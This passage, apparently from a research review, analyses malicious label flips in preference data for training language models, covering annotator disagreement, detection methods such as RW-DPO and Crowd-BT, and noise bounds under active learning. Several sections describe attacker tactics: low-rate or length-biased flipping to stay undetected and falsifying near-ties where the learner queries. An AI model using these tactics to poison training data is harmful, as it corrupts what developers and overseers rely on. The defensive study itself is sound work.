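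Zhang and colleagues used a cruder approximation that replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. Influence then measures only whether a comparison's gradient agrees with the validation gradient and ignores leverage. They split 5,000 comparisons into thirds by this score and continued training two small language models on each third. Training on the middle third steadily improved performance on held-out comparisons, while the lowest third made it worse and the highest third led to overfitting.

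They also found that a comparison could help one model and harm another. If the same is true of flips, an attacker who uses a substitute model to choose which labels to flip may choose the wrong ones for the real model.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) compares influence functions with plain gradient similarity on one small dataset. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones. Leverage could explain the difference, since the inverse Hessian used in influence functions gives extra weight to directions with few labels, where there are few honest labels to offset a false one.

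## Can a malicious flip on a close pair be told from honest disagreement?

Honest annotators often disagree about close comparisons, so a single false label on a close pair can't show whether an annotator is malicious, though a series of them may. The number of labels needed depends on how strongly honest annotators favor one response, which also determines how much harm the false labels do.

### How often honest annotators disagree

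For *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark of multi-episode drama, five people judged each of 96 pairs. All five agreed on 54 pairs, four agreed on 20, and only three agreed on 21. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five annotators compare 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements, one annotator chose a tie while another chose a side. An interface with no tie option would turn many of those ties into guesses. When *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive, two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if both chose at random.

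People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 judgments after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper calls this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion to report.

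Published agreement figures can look much better than this because developers filter the data first. Developers often measure agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers checked every annotation at least twice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but they had kept only the three annotations per pair that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely.

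*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual annotations, including those that the usual filters remove. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset (kappa 0.268) and 24% in HelpSteer2 (kappa 0.389). A disagreement could have several causes, and the most common was length, which contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of disagreements respectively, vague prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%.

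Experts can disagree honestly too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to differing clinical philosophies. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates this kind of systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation such as a careless click. A malicious labeler with an agenda also produces systematic variation, so a consistent pattern doesn't show that the disagreement is honest.

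According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement in its early RLHF work in 2022, although it banned a small number whose data were very poor.

### How much evidence each label gives

Suppose that a share $p$ of honest annotators prefer the more popular response, and that a dishonest annotator always reports the opposite of their honest choice. This annotator, the reverser, votes for the unpopular response with probability $p$. Each unpopular vote multiplies the odds that the annotator is a reverser by $p/(1-p)$, and each popular vote divides them by the same amount. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises on average by

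$$p\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

per label. The unit is the nat, and evidence of 100 to 1 takes $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats.

| Honest majority's share $p$ | Evidence per label (nats) | Labels for 100 to 1 | Shift in the average label, $2p-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.020 | 229 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.081 | 57 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.339 | 14 | 0.40 |
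| 0.90 | 1.758 | 3 | 0.80 |

The label counts are averages, so at $p=0.55$ about half of all reversers would still fall short of 100 to 1 after 229 labels. The labels can come from different pairs, but the developer has to know how honest people would split on each pair.

Melo and colleagues report that annotators typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. Two honest annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so if every pair were equally contested, $p$ would be between 0.72 and 0.85. The evidence against a reverser who answered randomly selected questions would then reach 100 to 1 in about 4 to 11 labels. It would take hundreds of labels if an acquisition rule sent the same person only pairs with $p=0.55$.

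Most annotators never give that many labels. Wang and colleagues had more than 6,400 people label 40,476 pairs, with three to five labels per pair, which averages roughly 20 to 30 labels per person. An annotator can also hide by lying less often. At $p=0.9$, it would take about 156 labels to reach 100 to 1 against someone who reverses one label in ten, compared with 3 against someone who reverses them all.

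### On a true tie, reversed labels do little

The last column of the table shows why reversers are hard to catch on close pairs. Reversing every label changes the popular response's expected share of the vote from $p$ to $1-p$, a shift of $2p-1$. The shift is 0.80 on a pair that honest people split 90–10 and 0.10 on one they split 55–45. On an exact tie, reversed labels have the same distribution as honest ones, so no test can find the reverser there, but the labels also don't mislead the model on average.

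Each flip on a tied pair shifts the gradient by the full vector $v$, but a reverser turns wins for A into wins for B as often as wins for B into wins for A, so the shifts cancel.

Near a tie, each label gives evidence of about twice the square of the shift that the reverser causes in the label's probability. Halving the shift means it takes about four times as many labels to catch the reverser, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden this way has to accept a small effect.

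### Always voting one way

The shifts cancel only if the attacker flips labels without regard to their direction. If the attacker always votes for the longer response, the shifts can accumulate.

Suppose honest people split evenly on a set of pairs, length plays no part in their choices, and a dishonest annotator gives 50 of the 1,000 labels. If this person reverses every honest choice, the longer response still wins about 500 times. If they always vote for the longer response, it wins about 525 times and the log-odds in its favour rise from 0 to 0.10. A strong adversary, who can flip any 50 labels, would flip only votes for the shorter response, bringing the total to about 550 and the log-odds to 0.20. The model would then favour longer responses in other comparisons, including those on which people agree.

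A developer looking only at the total would probably miss the annotator with 50 labels, since 525 wins out of 1,000 is within the normal range for coin tosses. Sorting the votes by annotator shows the pattern. Seven votes in a row for the longer response are 128 times as likely from someone who always picks it as from someone tossing a coin. A developer who doesn't know which feature the attacker chose, and checks 1,000 of them, would need about 17 votes in a row for similar confidence. The attacker could instead vote for the longer response only 60% of the time. That would take about 229 labels to detect, but it would add only five extra votes for longer responses among this person's 50 labels.

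Researchers can use regression to look for such patterns in ordinary data, where length is correlated with quality. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits a logistic regression that predicts people's votes from twelve features covering length, format, quality and the use of personal information. Fitting a separate regression to each annotator's votes would show which annotators' votes depend unusually strongly on length. But this needs many labels per person, and that study had 821 usable judgments from 87 people, or about nine each.

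Many honest people prefer longer or shorter answers, so a strong pattern doesn't prove malice either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who judged harm less consistently gave harm ratings 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so a developer who screens out unusual voters may change what the model learns even if none of those voters lied. Repeating questions would not catch an attacker who always votes for the longer answer, because those votes are perfectly consistent.

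### The dangerous case

A flip is most dangerous when the model's prediction is uncertain, honest people would agree, and only one person is asked. In the South African president example, the model predicts 50:50, but perhaps 95% of honest annotators would choose the Ramaphosa answer. Reversing that label shifts its expected value by 0.90. The label also has high leverage if few earlier labels are relevant to the question, and the model's prediction gives no basis for doubting it.

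In principle, a malicious flip should be easiest to catch on a pair where honest annotators nearly always agree, provided the developer knows which answer they would give. If they give the same answer with probability $p=0.95$, two reversed labels are enough to favor malice over honest disagreement by 100 to 1. But with one label per pair, the developer sees only the false answer. A second annotator would probably contradict it.

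The model's predictions don't reliably show where people agree. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way predict almost as large a reward difference when annotators disagree about a pair as when they agree. A smallest-margin rule will therefore miss some pairs on which people are evenly split and select some on which they would agree. An ideal information-gain rule would skip the evenly split pairs, leaving those on which a successful lie does the most harm.

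### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

The Dawid-Skene method (1979) estimates the true answers and each annotator's accuracy together. In its simplest form, it starts from the majority vote on each item and measures how often each annotator matches it. It then recalculates the answers, weighting each annotator's vote by $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is their estimated accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. An annotator who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is right 10% of the time gets a negative weight, so their votes count for the opposite answer. If two annotators with 80% accuracy choose A and one with 10% accuracy chooses B, the estimated chance that A is correct is 99%, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand.

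*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies an estimate of this kind to preference data and uses the results to weight the training signal. The method needs overlap between the samples that different annotators label, which is often missing. *HelpSteer2* had about 1,000 annotators, and the same people rarely labeled a common set of samples. An active learner that asks one person about each pair produces no overlap.

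Crowd-BT, from 2013, can compare annotators who answered different questions because it combines their reliability with the Bradley-Terry model. Annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, and the chance that this annotator reports a preference for response $a$ over $b$ is

$$\eta_k\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_b-r_a).$$

Crowd-BT estimates the rewards and each annotator's reliability $\eta_k$ together. A reliability of 1 means the annotator reports their honest choices, 0.5 means their labels carry no information, and 0 means they always reverse their honest choices. If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives either label a probability of 0.5 whatever $\eta_k$ is, so Crowd-BT doesn't penalise an annotator for being in the minority on a tie.

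Liu and colleagues describe a related model with a rationality parameter for each annotator, which controls how closely their choices follow the reward. They note that this model reduces a person's behaviour to one number that is the same in every context. Crowd-BT has the same weakness. An annotator who is normally right 90% of the time but reverses every label on a topic that makes up 5% of their queue still has an overall accuracy of 86%. If an active learner queries few other annotators on that topic, the low accuracy there will be hard to notice.

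### Estimating how reliable each label is

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison its own weight $w$ instead. If the current model thinks the reported winner is better with probability $q$, their method, RW-DPO, models the chance of the label as

$$wq+(1-w)(1-q).$$

Training starts with ordinary DPO, with every label's weight $w$ set to 1. The method then lowers the weights of labels that contradict the model's predictions strongly enough, retrains, and repeats. At $w=0.5$ a label has no effect, and below 0.5 it pushes the model in the opposite direction. A penalty on low weights keeps $w$ at exactly 1 for labels that agree with the model's predictions or contradict them only mildly.

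Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can do with one label per comparison. Even if the developer knew the true reward gap $d$, and flipped and unflipped labels were equally common, the best possible test would misclassify the label with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest annotator prefers the lower-scoring response 50% of the time at a tie, 27% at a score gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Malicious flips are usually rarer than honest votes of this kind on close pairs, which makes an accusation harder to support. If 5% of labels are flips, a vote for the lower-scoring response at a gap of 3 is about as likely to be honest as malicious. Identifying every flip in a dataset of $n$ comparisons requires gaps of about $\ln n$, or roughly 10 for 20,000 comparisons.

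RW-DPO was tested in simulations with a linear reward, where 5% or 10% of the labels were flipped, all on pairs with a gap above a chosen minimum. In another experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 19,852 comparisons, some of them flipped at random.

| Test | Flips flagged | Unflipped labels flagged | Flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, gap at least 1.5 | 70% | 1.2% | 83% |
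| Simulation, gap at least 2.5 | 87% | 1.1% | 87% |
| Simulation, gap at least 3.5 | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Simulation, gap at least 4.5 | 98% | 0.5% | 94% |
| Language model, 10% flipped | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| Language model, 20% flipped | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| Language model, 30% flipped | 30% | 13% | 50% |

RW-DPO detects flipped labels well when the pairs are clear and the model is simple. On the language model, it missed about 70% of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. With the settings used there, it could only reduce the influence of suspicious labels, not reverse them.

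*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), the main competing method in these tests, treats each label as possibly clean, flipped or tied. It standardises the model's predicted gap in favour of the reported winner to get a score $z$. A high $z$ gives more weight to the clean state, a very negative $z$ to the flipped state, and a $z$ near zero to the tied state. In the training loss, the clean weight applies to a term that reinforces the label, the flipped weight to one that reverses it, and the tied weight to one that shrinks the predicted gap.

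The tie weight rises only slightly with human disagreement. On MultiPref it averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs that divided annotators and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. But when Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model, flipped pairs received no more correction than the others. PLC-DPO doesn't make yes-or-no decisions, so for the simulations Luo and colleagues counted a label as flagged if the flipped state had the highest weight. By that measure, PLC-DPO flagged 95% to 100% of the flips but also 14% to 18% of the unflipped labels.

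RW-DPO and PLC-DPO nevertheless produced better language models than plain DPO. With 30% of training labels flipped, RW-DPO won 55.1% of comparisons with a model trained by DPO on clean labels, PLC-DPO won 54.0%, and plain DPO won 34.5%. Detecting flipped labels can't be the whole explanation, because both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, winning 52.8% and 53.8% of comparisons. At 30% flips, they also predicted preferences on clean held-out pairs less accurately than plain DPO, with 61.2% accuracy for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO, compared with 65.3%.

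Neither DPO nor RW-DPO works well against an attacker who favours one feature. Luo and colleagues simulated flips concentrated on comparisons with a large value of a feature unrelated to the true preference. With 10% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's estimate pointed 14 degrees away from the true preference and DPO's 16, compared with 9 for a model trained on correct labels. With 30% flipped, RW-DPO was off by 36 degrees and DPO by 37. Luo and colleagues also describe flipping labels exactly where two sets of values disagree, so that the labels look like honest reports of the wrong values. DPO moves towards those values, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO fit, stays near them.

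Close predictions cause a further problem for an active learner. RW-DPO gives full weight to a label when the model predicts no clear preference, so it would give full weight to a false answer to the president question. PLC-DPO may treat the same comparison as a tie, which would weaken false and honest labels equally. Later labels on related questions could make the model confident enough to discount the false answer, provided the learner asks those questions and most replies are honest.

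## What does learning theory guarantee when some labels are malicious?

Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied how accurate a model will be if false labels cannot be found and stay in the training data. Most of this work covers learners that sort inputs into two classes. The results apply to preference learning when the learner only has to predict the winner of each comparison, not the size of the reward gap.

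### Comparisons as a halfspace problem

Under a linear reward model with true parameters $\theta^*$, the sign of $\theta^{*\top}z$ shows which of two responses is better, where $z$ is again the difference between their features. The vectors $z$ for which the first response is better form a halfspace, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and ties lie on the boundary. The learner's error rate is the share of comparisons in the pool where it predicts the wrong winner.

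Swapping the two responses turns $z$ into $-z$ and reverses the label, so the boundary always passes through the origin and its two sides are mirror images. This makes the problem easier than learning a boundary that may miss the origin, where one side may hold very few points and the learner has to find some of them first. According to *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), passive algorithms for such boundaries cannot be converted into active ones that need few labels, even if the data are Gaussian.

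### Noise models from mild to severe

Random classification noise flips each label independently with the same probability $\eta < 1/2$. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under this noise. This is possible because each label is still more likely to be correct than incorrect.

Under bounded (Massart) noise, each comparison has its own flip probability, up to a cap $\eta$ below one half. Honest labels still form the majority on every comparison, but the variation in flip probability can mislead simple methods. Zhang, Shen and Awasthi (2020), in *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise*, point out that minimising a convex loss once over all the data may leave an error that more labels cannot remove. Fitting a linear Bradley-Terry model by logistic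 regression is one such method.

Adversarial label noise removes the limit on how often labels for any one comparison can be false. The attacker may falsify every label on some comparisons and none on others, as long as at most a fraction $\eta$ of the labels in the pool are false. The attacker chooses which labels to falsify before the learner draws any examples.

Malicious noise corrupts the inputs as well as the labels. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, analyses a model in which each draw has a probability $\eta$ of coming from an attacker, who can submit any input with any label. The attacker knows the true boundary and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. A harsher model, called nasty noise, also lets the attacker delete honest examples.

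The strong adversary with a flip budget $C$ fits none of these models exactly, because it is limited by the number of labels it flips and acts after seeing each query. Di and colleagues prove bounds for dueling bandits that depend on the number of flips. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) studies an attacker who decides whether to corrupt each label before the learner sees the sample.

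### Querying a narrowing band

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, gave the first efficient active algorithms for halfspaces with guarantees under adversarial label noise and malicious noise. The learner starts with a direction $w$ less than 90 degrees from the true one, and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw unlabelled comparisons and discard those outside a band around the current boundary, keeping only those with $|w^\top z|$ below a set width.
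2. Ask for labels on the comparisons that remain.
3. Fit a new direction to these labels, searching only within a set distance of the old one.
4. Shrink the band and the search distance by a constant factor.

Since the error at least halves in each round, reaching a 1% error rate takes at most about seven rounds. The rule resembles smallest-margin selection, but the learner samples at random inside the band instead of always taking the closest comparison.

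The method works because the directions still under consideration agree on nearly all comparisons outside the band. If the band holds 10% of the pool and the new direction gives the wrong winner for 10% of the comparisons inside it, these mistakes affect only 1% of the pool. The learner can therefore reach high overall accuracy by being moderately accurate on a series of increasingly close comparisons.

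For label $y=\pm1$, the learner minimises a hinge loss,

$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{y\,w^\top z}{\tau}\right),$$

where the scale $\tau$ shrinks along with the band. Flipping a label changes this loss by at most $2|w^\top z|/\tau$. As with the logistic loss, a false label adds a larger penalty when the predicted gap is wide. Inside the band all the gaps are narrow, which limits the penalty from each false label.

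Asking only about near-ties helps this learner withstand much more noise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the target error rate and $d$ the number of features. Awasthi and colleagues note that minimising a hinge loss once over all the data tolerates a noise rate of about $\varepsilon^2/\sqrt d$. Restricting the minimisation to the band raises this to about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, and a closer analysis of how much $w^\top z$ varies there raises it to a constant times $\varepsilon$. With 4,096 features and a target of 10%, these expressions come to 0.016%, 0.16% and 10% before constants and logarithmic factors.

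### How the band concentrates false labels

Narrowing the band also gives the attacker an opportunity. If a share $\eta$ of all labels is false and the band holds a share $b$ of the pool, the error rate inside the band is

$$\frac{P(\text{false label and inside the band})}{P(\text{inside the band})}\;\le\;\frac{\eta}{b}.$$

Awasthi and colleagues use this bound in their proof. An attacker reaches it by placing every false label inside the band. If 1% of all labels are false, this makes 10% of the labels false in a band that holds 10% of the pool, and 50% in a band that holds 2%.

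An attacker who inserts fake comparisons, as malicious noise allows, gets a slightly lower rate. The fakes add to the honest comparisons in the band instead of replacing them, so they make up $\eta/(\eta+(1-\eta)b)$ of the band. A dishonest annotator who answers a random 1% of the queries supplies 1% of the labels in any band.

| Share of the pool in the band | Attacker places 1% false labels in advance | Attacker inserts 1% fake comparisons | Annotator answers a random 1% of queries |
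|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 17% | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 34% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 1% |

For example, suppose an attacker has falsified 1,000 labels in a pool of 100,000 comparisons, all within a band of 2,000. An active learner that asks for 200 labels in the band receives about 100 false ones, while a learner that asks for 200 at random from the whole pool receives about two.

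The attacker needs to know where the band will be. Early bands depend on the learner's starting point, but later ones close in on the true boundary. An attacker who knows what honest people prefer can falsify the labels on true near-ties in advance and wait for the learner to reach them. Near-ties matter because the learner requests labels there, even if flipping one moves the model no further than a flip elsewhere.

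A 50% error rate in the band does limited damage because the band is only 2% of the pool. The labels no longer locate the boundary, but the search distance keeps the new direction near the old one, so the resulting errors amount to a small multiple of 2% of the pool. The learner that asked 200 random questions can't locate the boundary that precisely either, because only about four of its labels fall in the band.

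The dishonest annotator with a random 1% of the queries faces much tighter limits. If honest people never disagreed, this annotator could create only bounded noise with a cap of 1%, whichever labels they falsified. Honest disagreement loosens this limit slightly. Suppose a share $p$ of honest annotators prefer the better response and the dishonest one always votes against it. The better response then gets $0.99p$ of the votes, which is a majority unless $p$ is below 50.5%. With 5% of the queries, the annotator could reverse the majority where $p$ is below 52.6%, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a reward gap of less than about 0.11.

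An attacker who adds fake comparisons chooses their features as well as their labels. Awasthi and colleagues describe a falsely labelled example that lies very close to the true boundary but has an extremely long feature vector. A small change in $w$ produces a large change in its predicted gap, so its loss can outweigh the losses of the honest examples. An information-based acquisition rule would rank such a comparison highly because it is a near-tie with very high leverage.

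One defence gives less weight to comparisons that vary too much in the directions the learner is still considering. Honest comparisons inside a narrow band vary little in those directions, so extreme fakes are easier to spot. In *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, Shen and Zhang (2021) compute such weights before asking for any labels in a round, then query a random sample drawn according to them.

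### What the learner can still achieve

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$ if the rate of malicious noise exceeds

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose two possible boundaries disagree only about a group of comparisons that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the pool. Each training example is an honest draw from this group, with the true label, with probability $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$. With probability $\eta$, the attacker controls the example and submits a comparison from the same group with the opposite label. When $\eta=(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, both labels appear equally often and the data look the same whichever boundary is correct. If $\varepsilon$ is a target error rate of 5%, this happens at a noise rate $\eta$ of 4.76%.

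The limit holds for any number of labels and any amount of computation, with random selection as well as active learning. The band algorithm comes within a constant factor of it. Awasthi and colleagues prove that their learner reaches error rate $\varepsilon$ under adversarial label noise or malicious noise whenever $\eta<C\varepsilon$, for some positive constant $C$. The learner stops narrowing the band once the band contains a share of the pool proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the false-label rate inside never exceeds a constant times $\eta/\varepsilon$. Every round therefore succeeds if $\eta$ is a small enough fraction of $\varepsilon$.

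Active selection therefore lowers the noise rate that the learner can withstand by at most a constant factor. That constant could still matter a great deal in practice, and the theorem does not give its value.

Later work reduced the number of labels needed. *On the Power of Localized Perceptron for Label-Optimal Learning of Halfspaces* (Shen, 2021) replaced the full fit in each round with a series of small updates and cut the number's dependence on the number of features from quadratic to linear. Shen and Zhang reduced the number further under malicious noise when only $s$ of the $d$ features affect the true preference. For bounded noise, *Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov Noise* (Zhang and Li, 2021) improved the dependence on the noise rate.

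| Algorithm | Noise | Tolerated rate | Labels, leaving out logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | Adversarial label, malicious | Proportional to $\varepsilon$ | $d^2$ |
| Shen | Adversarial label | Proportional to $\varepsilon$ | $d$ |
| Shen and Zhang | Malicious | Proportional to $\varepsilon$ | $s$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bounded | Anything below 50% | $d/(1-2\eta)^4$ |
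| Zhang and Li | Bounded | Anything below 50% | $d/(1-2\eta)^2$ |

These label counts depend on the target error rate $\varepsilon$ only through its logarithm. By contrast, two passive algorithms that Shen lists for adversarial label noise need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $d/\varepsilon^4$ labels. At a target error rate of 1%, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ alone is 10,000.

False labels do more harm when an attacker chooses where they go than when the same number fall on random queries. Under bounded noise, the learner can make its error arbitrarily small by collecting more labels. At a noise rate $\eta$ of 1%, it needs only about 4% more labels than with no noise, by the factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. Under 1% adversarial label noise, no number of labels can guarantee an error rate far below 1%.

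### When the label saving disappears

The logarithmic label counts require either a target error no lower than a multiple of the noise rate, or a cap on the noise that keeps every comparison away from 50:50. Agnostic learning makes neither assumption. The learner must get within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable error for any labels.

Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that this requirement removes the exponential saving. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) explains the result with a pool that contains a single input. In a preference version of this example, people choose response A over B with probability either $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, and the learner has to find out which. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, or about 10,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. The acquisition rule makes no difference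 because there is only one comparison to ask about.

An attacker can make the labels split close to 50:50 on comparisons where honest people agree. If a topic makes up 2% of the pool, falsifying half of its labels does this with an overall noise rate of 1%. Kääriäinen also showed that active learning's saving in labels disappears, even without false labels, if the true rule lies outside the set of rules the learner considers.

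Active learning still needs fewer labels than passive learning when some labels are malicious, but the savings are smaller. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that the leading term in the label count is always smaller for the best active learner than for passive learning. The ratio of the two terms is proportional to the lowest error rate any rule in the class can achieve. Up to a constant, the active learner needs about a twentieth as many labels if that rate is 5%, and about a quarter as many if it is 25%.

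Honest disagreement on near-ties alone violates the cap that bounded noise requires. Tsybakov noise allows this disagreement but limits how many comparisons lie near 50:50, using an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Close to a tie, the majority's lead grows in proportion to the gap between the two options, so $\alpha=\tfrac12$ if the pool has no unusual concentration of near-ties.

With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the rates that Zhang and Li report are about $d/\varepsilon^{1.5}$ labels for the best passive learner and $d/\varepsilon$ for the best active one, where $\varepsilon$ is now the excess over the lowest possible error. For an excess of 1%, the active learner needs about a tenth as many labels. But neither learner is computationally efficient, and Zhang and Li's own efficient algorithm beats the passive rate only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.585, even under their more favourable version of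 the noise condition.

A learner that assumes a logistic model for the labels can sometimes do much better. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example in which active learning improves exponentially on passive learning. But the labels in that setting follow a logistic model, which an attacker's labels may not do.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) reduces the number of labels needed under Tsybakov noise by estimating how noisy each comparison is and querying the noisiest ones less. This is sensible when nobody is manipulating the labels, but an attacker who can make the labels on a topic look evenly split might use the same rule to stop the learner from asking about it.

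Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recover the exponential saving by letting the learner abstain and counting each abstention as slightly less than the expected error of a coin toss, such as 0.49 of an error. In the one-comparison example, abstaining counts as 0.49 while the better of the two answers has an expected error of $0.5-\varepsilon$, so the learner meets its target without requesting a label. A developer could treat an abstention as a tie or send the comparison to an expert. This works well for true ties, but the attacker who splits the labels on 2% of the pool would still keep the model from learning a preference there.

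Agnostic guarantees also measure error against the labels the learner receives, including the false ones. Suppose honest labels follow a halfspace exactly and an attacker falsifies 1% of them. The honest boundary then disagrees with 1% of the received labels. A learner whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best rule's may disagree with 2% of the received labels, and with the honest boundary on up to 3% of comparisons.

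### When the attacker changes the structure behind the queries

All of these attackers work at least partly through false labels. In *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (COLT 2026), Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study an attack in which every label is correct. In their main example, a learner looks for fake accounts in a social network. It can investigate any account and learn for certain whether it is fake, and it uses the links between accounts to choose which ones to investigate.

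The attacker may add as many fake accounts as there are real ones and link them to each other in any pattern. Reaching real people is harder, so the attacker can connect the fakes to at most $k$ real accounts, though with any number of links to each. When fakes make up a sizeable share of the network, the learner can find them with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of fakes after roughly $k/\varepsilon$ investigations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=10\%$, that is about 500 investigations.

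The guarantee requires the real network to be well connected, meaning that every large group of real accounts has many more than $k$ neighbours outside the group. Otherwise the fakes may look like an ordinary community with few outside ties. On some networks, general-purpose bounds for active learning are no better than investigating everyone, because so many different sets of accounts satisfy the limit on outside ties.

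The connectivity condition is severe because the permitted $k$ shrinks with the sixth power of the share of accounts the learner may misclassify. If that share is 10%, the attacker can reach at most about one real account per million, up to an unspecified constant. The result is still useful because it proves that the harm from structural attacks can be bounded and can grow in proportion to the attacker's reach. A preference learner also relies on structure when it chooses queries, namely the features of the responses in its candidate pool, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

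### Which assumptions fail for language models

The band guarantees under adversarial label noise and malicious noise are proved for inputs that follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has mean zero, equal variance in every direction, and a density with a single peak and thin tails, like a standard Gaussian. Under this assumption, halving the width of a narrow band roughly halves its share of the pool.

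Rescaling can equalise the variances of language-model features, but it won't merge separate clusters of comparisons about code, medicine and poetry into a single peak. Comparisons between near-paraphrases also concentrate around $z=0$, where every direction predicts a tie. If they made up half the pool, every band would contain at least half of it, so a 1% share of false labels in the pool could rise to at most 2% within a band, but the learner would waste many of its queries.

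The distribution of honest comparisons also has to stay fixed during learning. In Muldrew and colleagues' loop, the current model writes new responses in every round, so false labels can change the pool as well as the boundary. If training also updates the network's features, each comparison's position changes too. Even with frozen features, people's preferences may not fit any halfspace exactly, in which case Kääriäinen's result for rules outside the learner's class applies.

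Honest disagreement is a more immediate problem. At the agreement rates that Melo and colleagues report, 15% to 28% of honest labels could be minority votes. Under adversarial label noise, those votes count towards $\eta$ just as lies do. Because the guarantee requires $\eta<C\varepsilon$, it would then hold only for target error rates too high to be of much use, even without an attacker.

The label counts are also too large to help plan a labeling budget. With 4,096 features, $d^2$ is about 17 million labels per round. If only 20 features matter and the target error is 5%, Shen and Zhang's bound, $s\log^4(d/\varepsilon)$, is about 330,000 labels before constants and further logarithmic factors, or about eight times the size of HelpSteer3. These are upper bounds, so a real learner may need far fewer labels, but the theorems don't show how many.

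The guarantees limit the total number of mistakes but not which comparisons the model gets wrong. A model with a 1% error rate may get every comparison about medication doses wrong if those comparisons make up 1% of the pool.

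## What happens when the first labels are the corrupted ones?

A noise rate gives the share of labels that are false, but not when they arrive. Timing matters in active learning because each label helps decide which questions come next. The simplest case is a search for a single number.

### One lie in a binary search

Suppose a developer scores pairs of responses from 0 to 1 by how much longer one is than the other. Everyone prefers the longer response if the score is below 0.30 and the shorter one if it is above. The developer wants to find this threshold.

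Binary search queries the midpoint of the range that could still contain the threshold, then discards half the range. The first query is at 0.5. An honest annotator would choose the shorter response, leaving the range from 0 to 0.5, but a liar chooses the longer one, so the learner keeps 0.5 to 1. Every later answer is honest, so annotators choose the shorter response at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the learner moves down each time. After ten honest answers, it has placed the threshold between 0.5 and 0.5005. It can't go below 0.5, so its error stays at 0.20 however many labels it collects.

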